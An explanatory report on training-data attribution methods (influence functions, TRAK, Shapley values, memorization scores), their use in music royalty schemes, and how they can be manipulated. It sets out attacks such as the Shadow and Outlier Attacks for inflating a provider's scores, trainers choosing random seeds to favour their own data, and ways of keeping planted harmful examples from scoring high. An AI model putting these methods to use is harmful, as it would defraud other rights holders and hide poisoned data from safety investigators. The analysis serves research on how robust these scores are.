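# Robustness of Training-Data Attribution Scores to Adversarial Manipulation

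## What attribution scores measure and who has reason to change them

Training-data attribution methods score how much each training example affected a machine-learning model's behavior. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The finished parameters don't record what each example contributed, so attribution methods try to estimate it afterwards. Researchers use these methods to debug models and find bad data. They have also proposed using them to divide money among the people whose work a model learned from. People who stand to gain or lose money from a score would then have a reason to change it. A score is robust if it stays close to what it is supposed to measure even when someone tries to manipulate it.

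### One prediction and three training examples

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "husky" or "wolf", and gives "husky" a probability of 0.80 for a new photograph of a husky. We can remove one training example, retrain the model on the rest, and test it on the same photograph. The table shows the results for three examples, each removed separately, with invented figures.

| Training example removed | Probability of "husky" after retraining | Retraining effect |
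|---|---|---|
| A: a husky in a similar pose | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| B: a wolf in a dark forest | 0.80 | 0 |
| C: a husky that an annotator mislabeled "wolf" | 0.86 | −0.06 |

Example A helped the prediction, B made no difference and C hurt it. In general, write f for the output of interest and S for the training set. The retraining effect of an example z is then

effect(z) = f(model trained on S) − f(model trained on S without z)

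The definition also applies when z is a group of examples, such as a singer's whole catalog. Most researchers treat the retraining effect as the ground truth. An attribution score is the number a particular method assigns to an example for a chosen output or test set, and the estimator error is the difference between that score and the retraining effect.

Retraining without each example in turn is an awkward ground truth because a set of n examples requires n further training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. The results are also noisy because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce slightly different models, so the 0.09 for example A is meaningful only as an average over repeated runs.

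### Estimating the effect without retraining

The influence function, which comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, replaces retraining with calculus. It starts from the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and asks what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard form:

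I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which moving the parameters raises the loss on z fastest, so it describes how z pulls on the model. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the pull into an actual shift of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the rest of the data constrain the model weakly. The test gradient ∇L(z_test) then converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test example. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

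A positive result means that giving z more weight raises the test loss, as with the mislabeled husky, and a negative result means that z helps. Dividing the result by n approximates how much including z in training changes the test loss. Royalty proposals usually replace the test loss in the formula with the likelihood of the output. This flips the sign, so a high score means that the example is helpful.

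The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Practitioners therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small constant on the diagonal, and use techniques such as EK-FAC to avoid constructing a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier experiments in which the estimates differed from the results of exact retraining, so some estimator error is present even without an attack.

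TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the same shape and makes it cheaper:

TRAK(z, z_test) = φ(z_test)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(z) · (1 − p)

Here φ(z) is the gradient of the model's output on z, compressed by a random projection, and Φ stacks these compressed gradients for the whole training set. ΦᵀΦ is in effect a covariance matrix, and its inverse takes the place of the inverse Hessian. The last factor contains p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z, so an example that the model fits confidently gets a small score. In practice, users average over several trained models.

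The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is better suited to scoring contributors than to scoring single examples. Let v(T) be the performance of a model trained on the data of a group T of contributors. Contributor i's Shapley value is the average of v(T with i) − v(T) over all orders in which the n contributors could join, where T is the group that joined before i. Suppose either of two providers alone would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, and both together would still give 80%. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a retraining effect of zero, but each has a Shapley value of 15 percentage points. The values always add up to the total gain, which is a large part of their appeal for dividing a payment.

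The memorization score turns the test on the training example itself:

mem(z) = Pr[correct on z | z in training set] − Pr[correct on z | z left out]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A prediction is "correct" if it matches the recorded label, so the mislabeled husky would probably score high: hardly any model would classify it as a wolf without having trained on it.

### Who gains from a high score, and who from a low one

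Attribution involves four parties. A data provider supplies examples, a model trainer builds the model and usually earns the revenue, a scorer computes the attribution scores, and an auditor checks the model or the scores for someone else. One organization may hold several of these roles, as when a trainer computes its own scores.

Payment is the use of attribution scores with the most developed theory. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a royalty model for AI-generated music. It starts from YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploaded videos against known recordings and passes revenue to the owners. Music generators seldom produce a copy that could be matched, so the proposal instead measures how much retraining without each training piece would change the log-likelihood of the generated piece (how readily the generator would produce it). Each rights holder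 then receives a share of what the generated piece earns.

Deng and colleagues tested whether scores that take little compute could stand in for retraining on two models that write symbolic music, one trained on 5,000 piano excerpts and the other fine-tuned on 28,000 transcribed excerpts of pop songs. They retrained each model without random subsets of the data and compared the resulting changes with the summed scores. For TRAK, the average rank correlation was 0.301 on the piano data and 0.366 on the pop songs; for LoGra, a related method, it was 0.354 and 0.410. They regard this as good enough to make the scheme feasible, which seems generous if the scores are to settle individual payments, since a correlation of 0.41 leaves a good deal of the ranking wrong. Both methods still did far better than three software measures of musical similarity, whose correlations on the pop songs were between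 0.014 and 0.068. When Deng and colleagues removed pieces that had high scores but sounded unlike a generated sample, the retrained model became markedly less likely to produce that sample, although payment based on similarity would have given the owners of those pieces nothing.

A training piece's payment depends on the payout rule as well as its score. In a simulation over 500 generated pieces, Deng and colleagues paid only the k highest-scoring training pieces for each output. With k = 1, 59.6% of the money went to the top 1% of training pieces. With k = 500, their share was 2.6% under equal splits and 10.8% when higher ranks received more. When k is small, a small change in score can be worth a lot to a piece's owner, because a piece just below the cut-off earns nothing and one just above it earns a full payment.

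In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) adopt the top-k rule because small scores are the least reliable. They define a provider's compensation share as the fraction of all paid places, k for each test example, that the provider's data hold. The shares sum to one, so a provider who gains places takes them from other providers. Wang and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can do this. With a fixed fee per place, the trainer's total bill stays the same, so the trainer has no stake in the ranking unless it got some of the training data free. In that case, it profits whenever those data occupy paid places. If payment rises with the score, the trainer gains from lower scores for all providers.

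Audits involve a less predictable set of interests. Deng and colleagues note that American copyright law requires both access and similarity for infringement, and that attribution could supply evidence of access. In such a dispute, the rights holder wants a high score for the contested work, while the trainer wants a low one and would like high scores for works it licensed. A company that sold a dataset as valuable wants it to score high when the customer checks its value, but low when an investigator is tracing pirated material. The trainer is best placed to get the scores it wants, because it controls the model and can change the scores by changing the model. An outside auditor depends on the trainer's cooperation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, point out that a collecting society could recompute scores with publicly available software, but only if the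 trainer grants access to the model.

Safety work can give data suppliers a reason to want low scores, the opposite of their incentive under royalties. An engineer starts from a bad output, ranks the training examples by their scores for that output, and inspects or deletes the highest-scoring ones. Zhu and Cangelosi list the detection of mislabeled and adversarial data among the uses of influence functions. Anyone who planted harmful examples wants them to score low, and so does a supplier who carelessly provided such examples and would be blamed for them. Both benefit if someone else's harmless data score high, since the engineer may delete those data and stop looking. A competitor might also want a rival's data to score high. The trainer mostly wants accurate scores, at least until it faces liability and would rather blame a supplier.

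These incentives check each other only weakly. A provider who pushes scores up for royalties can also rank higher on the list an investigator reads, but each score belongs to a particular output, so the provider can seek high scores on popular songs without changing its scores for harmful outputs.

### Scores in use in 2026

A Swedish scheme has gone furthest in requiring attribution by contract. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that STIM, a society that manages rights for some 100,000 music creators, had licensed its repertoire to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up for AI-generated music, and that Songfox would trace its outputs with technology from the company Sureel. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an approved attribution provider. The provider must determine which recordings and works influenced the generated music, and how much, and give the analyses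 to STIM. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes this third-party technology as neutral and mandatory.

STIM divides the fee for training equally among all works in the license, without using attribution scores. It bases the fee for generated music on attribution or, where attribution isn't reliable enough, on how the service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution a "relatively new and untested method" and asks for monthly analyses at first, partly to evaluate it. Licensees must therefore produce scores, but the terms don't show how much money, if any, has been paid based on them. The terms also don't define "influence", for example as the effect of retraining.

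Suno, a much bigger service that generates music and has more than two million paying subscribers, has announced no role for attribution in its payments. In September 2026 it launched models developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The labels earn money from the launch, but artists have no payment structure yet, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Suno pays labels and publishers, and that each label decides how to divide the royalties. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in a note that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) covers the note but mentions no method for dividing the money. The German society GEMA's *Two components* sets the rights holders'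 share at 30% of an AI provider's net income from the generative model.

Other arrangements are trials or preparations. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reported that the Canadian society SOCAN agreed in July 2026 to list the start-up Musical AI as an approved attribution partner. Musical AI's reports can be used in royalty calculations. Two organizations of independent music publishers, IMPEL and IMPF, are testing Sureel's technology on selected works in a closed environment, according to Music Week. That trial is closest to the audit use, since the publishers want to know whether they can detect that a model trained on their songs.

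Outside music, paying people by attribution score faces more basic obstacles. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and note that commercial services do not disclose their training data. *Attribution and AI Outputs* (Creative Commons, 2026) observes that a developer who trained on public web pages may know only a file's address. One page can also hold work by several people, so even a perfect score for the file would not establish whom to pay.

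The imprecision of attribution scores is a further reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogs of 22 artists, retrained it 22 times with one catalog missing, and compared the scores from two attribution methods with the retraining results. The methods ranked creators about equally well, but their scales differed by a factor of roughly a thousand, and their scores for several creators had opposite signs. At most one of the 22 creators had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. In a second test, on symbolic music by 100 artists, none did. Closing half of the welfare gap would require scores with 25 to 40 times the present signal-to-noise ratio. These results all came from data that had not been manipulated. Their economic model also suggests that flat fees persist because a platform interested only in profit does best with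 one, since it has to compensate creators for the risk of a noisy royalty.

In June, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, the provider that STIM names as an example in its terms. Warner says Sureel will continue as a standalone platform, and Sureel's chief executive told Music Week that its role is to provide a neutral calculation layer. Nothing suggests that Warner has interfered with any score. But if the purchase goes through, Warner, whose publishing arm holds over a million copyrights, will own a firm whose scores help determine what copyrights earn.

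## What counts as manipulation: the score, the real influence and the value of the data

An owner who edited scores by hand to favor its own catalog would clearly be manipulating them. Other cases are harder to judge, because a provider can also raise its score by supplying data that the model learns more from. To judge these cases, we have to ask what the provider could change, and whether the change affected only the score or also the model and the usefulness of the data.

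### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and on what budget. The attacker may want to inflate the scores of chosen data, hide data that affect the model by keeping their scores low, or shift credit or blame to someone else's data. The attacker's knowledge can range from the model's public predictions to its parameters and the whole training set. The budget limits how many examples the attacker can alter and by how much, and sometimes how often the attacker can query the model.

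Wang and colleagues assume a provider who wants a larger share of the compensation but can't see the other providers' data, the test examples, the model's parameters or the scores. The provider can still learn about the next model from the old one, because the trainer updates the model periodically and reuses most of the data. In one attack, the provider knows the distribution of the data and the training algorithm; in the other, it can only query the old model. In both, it may make only small changes to real examples. In most of the image tests, it supplies 100 of the 11,000 training examples.

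Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, assume a seller who doesn't know the exact valuation formula but can visibly distort its images. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) assumes that the attacker controls the valuation algorithm, which Do et al. consider a strong assumption. It is strong for an outside seller, but a trainer who computes its own scores already has that control. A method that withstands small pixel changes may still fail when a provider uploads copies, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated threat model.

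### Splitting a change in score

A score is the sum of the retraining effect and the estimator error, so whenever an attack moves it,

change in score = change in retraining effect + change in estimator error

Suppose a provider alters a photograph before supplying it, with these invented results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Retraining effect | 2 | 5 | +3 |
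| Estimator error | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The score has tripled from 2 to 6, but 3 of the 4 added points are real influence, because the model now depends more on the photograph. The other point is the attribution method's error. A perfect method would still have raised the score to 5, so the size of the rise alone doesn't measure how much error the attack caused.

When only one example changes, there is a shortcut for measuring the real part. The model trained without the photograph is the same before and after the attack, so it cancels:

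change in retraining effect = f(model trained with the altered photograph) − f(model trained with the original)

In the invented example, the output must have risen by 3. An investigator who has the original can check this by training on each version several times and comparing the average outputs. When many examples are altered, the cancellation holds only for the group as a whole, because each example's effect also depends on the others.

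The two terms can also offset each other. If the retraining effect of a harmful example rises by 3 while the estimator error falls by 3, the score does not change, and an auditor who looks only for unusual scores will miss the example. The calculation needs both quantities in the same units. Many attribution methods give scores that are useful only for ranking examples, so an investigator has to choose a conversion between them using clean data before examining the suspected attack.

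The third quantity is the value of the data, meaning how much they improve whatever the buyer wants from the model. A retraining effect concerns one chosen output or test set, and data can have a large effect on an output that nobody needs. For example, an attack by Do and colleagues replaces an image with its pseudoinverse (a generalization of the matrix inverse, applied to the grid of pixel values), rescales the result to look like image data and keeps the label. Doing this to ten handwritten digits raised their average memorization score by 0.62 on one network, from almost zero.

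The memorization score comes from retraining, so its rise was real influence, apart from sampling error. The networks learned to label the distorted digits because those digits were in the training set. Accuracy on test images barely changed. Do and colleagues argue that images that look meaningless to a person can still help a model generalize, which is a fair objection to discarding data because of how it looks. But they don't show that these images helped, and ten images in a training set of 60,000 could hardly have changed the accuracy either way.

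### Four hard cases

The first example is a provider who uploads the same photograph twice. Training on both copies doubles the photograph's weight, so retraining without the second copy can change the model. An influence function gives the two copies identical scores because their gradients are identical. If the model had already learned nearly everything it could from one copy, removing either changes little, and a high score is partly estimator error. Otherwise the scores may be quite accurate. In either case the second copy gives the buyer no new information, so the main fault is in a payment rule that pays per upload instead of per distinct work.

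A mislabeled example is different because it usually does harm. A method that gives a negative score to the husky labeled "wolf" is correct. If the rule pays only for positive scores, neither the method nor the rule has failed. Wang and colleagues leave the labels unchanged in their attacks partly for this reason, and partly because a trainer can spot wrong labels more easily than altered pixels.

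The same photograph would earn money under a rule that paid for memorization. The fault would lie in the payment rule, since the score would be accurate. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, obtained a similar result for self-influence, which measures how far an example stands out from the rest of the training data in the model's feature space. When they ranked training images by self-influence, the top 20% contained 94.1% of the corrupted labels. A market that paid for self-influence would therefore pay the most for the examples that should be checked first for errors.

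In Wang and colleagues' second attack, the provider changes an image's pixels until the old model loses confidence in the correct label, but so slightly that a person sees the same picture. The model then treats the image as an outlier, and the image's loss gradient, which is a factor in the influence formula, grows. The attack would fail if the score shrank again once the trainer updated the model. Wang and colleagues prove, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, that retraining shifts the influence score only slightly, by an amount of order k/n when k of the n training examples change.

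Their theorem concerns the score, and their experiments count paid places in the ranking. Neither separates real influence from estimator error. If retraining showed that the altered image had no more effect than the original, the method would be at fault. If the effect had risen along with the score, the method would have worked correctly, and the fault would lie in the payment rule, which rewarded an invisible change that gave the buyer nothing. The published results fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

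Finally, a provider may make useful data solely to earn a high score. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only parameter updates to a server. The attacker is the lowest-ranked of ten participants. It generates synthetic images for classes that are rare or missing in its own data, and chooses them so that its updates point in the direction the shared model is already improving. The attacker's share of the attribution rose in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and in one test on small color photographs it went from 5% to 17%.

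Gao and colleagues describe this as inflating a score while preserving the model's usefulness, but their accuracy results were mixed. Accuracy rose in three of the nine combinations, once from 70.1% to 77.2%. If the synthetic images caused that gain, the attacker supplied what the model lacked, and neither the method nor the payment rule failed. A songwriter who studies which styles a music service is short of, and writes songs in those styles, is also seeking a high score, but the service should be happy to pay because the motive doesn't change what the data are worth.

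In the other six combinations, accuracy fell, once by 4.4 percentage points, even though the attacker's share still rose. The word "attack" fits these results better than it fits the other three. Some of the mismatch may be noise between training runs. The evaluator adds up each participant's contribution over the rounds of training, so it may also be counting early gains that don't last until the end, which would overstate the contribution to the finished model.

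### Instability without an attacker

Attribution scores also change without manipulation, partly because of the random seeds that set a model's starting parameters and data order. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions. Runs with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. Scores also vary with the attribution method's settings, or hyperparameters, which *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says include the size of the random projection and the stage of training at which the method reads the model. Approximations to the Hessian add further error.

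Such noise can be larger than the influence that researchers are trying to measure. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise from initialization and the composition of training batches often dominates attribution values. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, put a number on it. They write the output of each retrained model as an expected value plus noise that averages to zero, and treat the attribution score in the same way. Researchers usually test a method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the outputs with the method's predictions. With k training runs per subset, noise multiplies the true correlation by

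1 / √(1 + λ/k)

where λ is the variance of the training noise divided by the variance that the choice of subset really causes. For a small image classifier, the median λ was 3.43. At that value, even a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. Two language models had much lower values, 0.19 and 0.39.

The effect of a single example is even harder to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) measured it for 50 text sequences in a training set of 1,024, which took 2,550 training runs of a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models that were each missing one of the 50 sequences. All models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same data order, so most of the shared randomness canceled out.

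A retraining effect defined as an average, even when measured well, can miss an example's influence on how much a model's output varies from run to run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found examples whose removal greatly changed this variation but hardly changed the average output. The retraining effect of such an example would be close to zero, and an attacker could in principle exploit the omission.

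A repeatable score isn't necessarily correct. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports that influence functions and TracIn, which sums gradient products over the course of training, both gave fairly stable rankings across seeds and stages of training, with stability scores of 0.85 and 0.80. The two methods can still disagree about which training data matter because they define influence differently.

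### The fragility debate

The best-known findings of instability concern influence functions. In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that the estimates matched retraining on a small image network with 2,600 parameters, and many researchers hoped they would work on larger ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this agreement held. They began with a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it.

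The correlation also depended on the test image. On Koh and Liang's network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 for the most influential training examples. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues tried two test images and found correlations below 0.15 for both. They warned that the ground truth was unreliable there, because training for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing one photograph.

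Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted the mismatch but explained it differently. They divided the gap between the estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, whereas an influence function describes a small move away from the finished model.
- The constant that practitioners add to the Hessian's diagonal holds the parameters close to where they were.
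- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also picks up the effect of further training.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues don't regard these as errors, because each reflects a difference in the question. They therefore defined the question that influence functions do answer, and called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To find the response to removing an example z, start from the trained parameters θₛ and choose new parameters θ that minimize

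D(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) · L(z; θ) + (c/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

D measures how far the new model's predictions on the training data differ from the old model's, on average. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, to mimic unlearning it, and the third penalizes changes to the parameters, with c setting the strength of the penalty. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was 0.01 for a simple network and −0.06 for the deeper ResNet-20. The correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 and 0.76, respectively. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions aren't inherently fragile, and that they accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining.

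Later work largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF as the target for large language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since derived influence functions without assuming a convex loss, as an approximation to an example's effect over a long training run. Given the noise measurements, some of the mismatch with retraining behind the lowest correlations may have been noise in the ground truth, because Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each of the 20 examples they removed per network.

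The change of question matters for payment, though. A royalty based on the retraining effect depends on how the model would have turned out without a song. The PBRF instead describes a finished model that has been nudged to unlearn the song while keeping its other predictions. That may be enough for finding mislabeled data, but a rights holder could reasonably object that the finished model still benefits from what it learned from the song. An attack on an influence function may also look mostly like estimator error when we compare the scores with retraining, but mostly like real influence when we compare them with the PBRF, so anyone who reports the split between error and influence has to name the ground truth.

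### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Basu and colleagues varied networks, settings and test examples but didn't include an attacker, so their results don't establish that someone could push a particular score up at will. Stability under random noise doesn't establish that a score is safe, either. Averaging over many seeds removes noise because the errors are independent and point in different directions. An attacker's altered data push the score in the same direction in every run, so averaging leaves that shift in place and only makes the estimate of it more precise.

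Random changes to the data are also a weak test, because most of them barely affect the score. For small changes, the score moves by about g · v, where v is the change to the image and g is the gradient of the score with respect to its pixels. An attacker who knows g can align v with it and move the score by ‖g‖ · ‖v‖. A random change of the same size in d dimensions typically moves it by only ‖g‖ · ‖v‖ / √d. A 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values, so the chosen change is about 55 times as effective. An attacker who must estimate g has a smaller advantage, but Wang and colleagues' chosen changes still moved compensation shares much further than random changes of the same size.

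TRAK's scores are especially sensitive to changes in directions where the training data hardly vary, because its inverse covariance matrix gives those directions the most weight. Li and colleagues found that the variances in the features of one image network differed by a factor of more than 100,000. An attacker can concentrate changes in the sensitive directions instead of spreading them over all directions, as random noise does. Li and colleagues describe TRAK's scores as accurate estimates, but with an ordinary distance measure they couldn't guarantee that any pair of training examples would stay in the same order under small changes to the data. This doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, since the bound may be too pessimistic, but it does show that accuracy on clean data doesn't by itself guarantee a stable order.

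An interested party that controls the settings can also exploit ordinary instability in the scores. Suppose a trainer computes royalties with ten random seeds and submits the run that most favors songs it owns. The trainer has manipulated the royalties by choosing the seed after seeing the results, even though every run is a legitimate use of the method and nobody has altered the data or the model. It could choose the projection size or the damping constant in the same way.

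## Inflating the scores of individual training examples

A data provider usually controls the data it uploads, but not the random seeds or the attribution method. Two groups have tested how far the choice of data alone can raise a score. Wang and colleagues made small changes to genuine examples and counted how many paid places went to the altered examples. Do and colleagues distorted images beyond recognition and measured how strongly networks memorized them. Both groups raised the scores, but only Do and colleagues clearly checked some of their results by retraining.

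### Two rounds of data and 100 paid places

Wang and colleagues' scenario has two rounds. In the first, providers supply data and the trainer builds a model. In the second, they supply more data, and the trainer builds an updated model from all the data, computes attribution scores for it and pays the providers. Between the rounds, the dishonest provider slightly alters real examples and submits them with their correct labels. Its payment will depend on scores in the updated model, which doesn't exist yet, so it has to plan the changes using a substitute.

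For each test example, the trainer ranks all training examples by score and pays for the top 100. If A is the set of examples from one provider and V is the test set, the provider's compensation share is

share(A) = (1 / (100 · |V|)) · Σ (number of examples from A in the top 100 for v)

where the sum runs over every test example v in V. A provider with 100 of the 11,000 training examples would have a share of about 0.0091 under a random ranking, which is slightly less than one paid place per test example. The shares before the attack were close to that, for instance 0.0098 in one setting and 0.0095 in another. In principle the share could reach 1, because 100 examples are enough to fill every paid place.

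The main tests used image models trained on handwritten digits or small color photographs, and a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare. The image models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters. Wang and colleagues computed the scores with influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley, which assigns Shapley values to single examples instead of contributors.

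### The Shadow Attack

In the Shadow Attack, the provider knows the training algorithm and has other data from the same distribution as the trainer's. It uses both to train its own "shadow" models, hoping they will resemble the updated model. The technique comes from membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular example.

The provider then needs a way to calculate which pixel changes would raise its scores. An influence function would be expensive here, because the provider would have to deal with the inverse Hessian at every step. The Shadow Attack uses a simpler surrogate, the product of two gradients:

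surrogate(z, v) = ∇L(v)ᵀ · ∇L(z)

This surrogate is the influence function with the Hessian left out and the sign reversed, so a high value means that training on z should lower the loss on v. The provider sets aside some of its data as stand-in test examples and computes their gradients on the shadow models. For each image it plans to submit, it calculates how changing each pixel would affect the surrogate, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the surrogate, and repeats. A limit on the total change keeps the image looking the same to a person.

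The attack can still transfer if the trainer uses a different attribution method, because influence functions and TRAK, like the surrogate, multiply some summary of the test example by a gradient of the training example. If a change makes the training gradient three times as long without changing its direction, the surrogate score and the influence score both triple, whatever matrix is between the two gradients in the influence score. A change to the gradient's direction transfers less reliably, because the inverse Hessian gives some directions much more weight than others, while the surrogate weights all directions equally.

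### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack exploits the fact that many attribution methods tend to give large scores to outliers, meaning examples that are unusual or difficult for the model. The provider only has to send images to the model from the first round and read the predictions. It doesn't need shadow models or any data from the trainer's distribution beyond its own examples.

TRAK's formula shows where the bias comes from. If the model gives the correct label of an ordinary image a probability p of 0.99, the last factor, 1 − p, is 0.01. If the provider alters the image so that p falls to 0.60, the factor becomes 0.40, and the score grows to 40 times its previous size even if nothing else changes. The formula's inverse covariance matrix adds to the effect because it gives extra weight to features that few other training examples have. In an influence function, the loss gradient ∇L(z)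 acts much like 1 − p, since it is close to zero for an example the model fits well and larger for one it fits badly.

This bias is partly justified. If a training set contains only one picture of a rare breed of dog, removing that picture may well change how the model labels the breed, while removing one of 5,000 similar huskies changes almost nothing. According to the theory behind memorization scores, which Do and colleagues take from Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, rare examples play an important part in how well a model generalizes. An attribution method that ignored outliers would miss these contributions. But a provider can exploit this bias by making an ordinary picture count as an outlier.

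To do that, the provider produces adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A provider who can only query the model can find these changes by trial and error, repeatedly altering a few pixels and keeping the changes that make the model less confident in the correct label. Attackers normally use adversarial examples to fool a finished model, but here the provider submits them as training data with the correct labels still attached.

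### How far the compensation shares rose

In the main tests, the Shadow Attack raised the compensation share to between 206% and 456% of its original value, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. The paper's table gives the share after the attack as a percentage of the share before, so 200% means that the share doubled, and the Outlier Attack's lowest result, 185%, is an increase of 85%. The abstract, however, describes compensation inflated "by at least 200%", which would ordinarily mean that it at least tripled.

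Two of the Shadow Attack's ratios also don't match the shares printed beside them. In its most successful test, the share rose from 0.0098 to 0.0477, which is 487% of the original, but the table lists 456.1%. In another, the share rose from 0.0095 to 0.0213, or 224%, but the table lists 217.3%. Rounding can't explain gaps this large. Wang and colleagues may have averaged the ratios from several runs, which generally gives a different result from dividing the average shares. Both discrepancies make the attack look slightly weaker than the shares do, so they don't undermine the main result. The abstract's "at least" is less well supported, because another test in the appendix gave the Shadow Attack a ratio of only 161.5%.

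In the setting where the Shadow Attack raised the share from 0.0095 to 0.0213, adding random noise to the images raised it to 0.0125. Noise therefore achieved about a quarter of the attack's gain without shadow models or optimization, and the rest came from choosing the changes. Some gain from noise is expected given the outlier bias, since noise also makes an image less like the rest of the training data.

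Even the best Shadow result gave the dishonest provider fewer than five of the 100 paid places per test example, but this raised its income to almost five times what it had been. The other providers' combined share fell from 0.9902 to 0.9523, so on average they each lost about 4% of their income, which an honest provider would probably not notice.

Surprisingly, the Outlier Attack had the highest ratio even though it requires less knowledge. One plausible reason is that the provider queries the trainer's actual model from the first round, while the other attack relies on shadow models that only resemble it. But the two attacks' ranges overlap, and the Outlier Attack also had the lowest ratio in the main tests, so it may not be stronger in general. Still, the results show that keeping the training algorithm and the other providers' data secret offers little protection if the trainer lets people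 query the model.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues' theorem that retraining shifts influence scores only slightly is meant to show that the Outlier Attack survives the model's update. The usual argument for such a bound goes as follows. Suppose that no training example has a gradient longer than G, and that the average loss is strongly convex, so that it curves upward by at least μ in every direction. Replacing m of the n training examples changes the average gradient at the old minimum by at most 2Gm/n. The minimum then moves by at most

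2Gm / (μn)

If the loss and its derivatives also vary smoothly, the influence scores change by an amount of the same order. Adding a single example changes them by order 1/n, so when n is large, an image with a large score on the old model should still have a large score on the updated one.

The theorem requires strong convexity, which regularized logistic regression satisfies and neural networks don't. A large network has directions in which the loss is flat, so μ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Networks can also often learn an unusual training example individually. In that case, p would rise back toward 1 during retraining, so 1 − p would shrink and much of the score would disappear. The experiments still suggest that the attack can work on neural networks, because the shares rose there too.

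Even where the theorem applies, it only carries a score from the old model to the new one. It doesn't show that the score was high and positive to begin with. For a given test example, write a for the vector that an influence function multiplies with the training gradient g. The score is then

a · g = ‖a‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between a and g)

Raising the loss on an image tends to make ‖g‖ larger, which increases the size of the score but keeps the sign set by the cosine. A score of +2 may become +6, and a score of −2 may become −6. In logistic regression on two classes of images with nonnegative pixel values, the plain gradient product is positive for images with the same label and negative for images with different labels. A husky image with a higher loss would then get higher scores for photographs of huskies and lower scores for photographs of wolves. The inverse Hessian can disturb this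 pattern, and deep networks have no such simple rule.

### Why larger swings can pay

The attack can succeed without controlling the sign because the trainer pays only for the 100 highest-ranked examples. If a provider's scores become more extreme in both directions, more of its examples reach the top 100, and it loses no money by having others ranked last instead of 101st.

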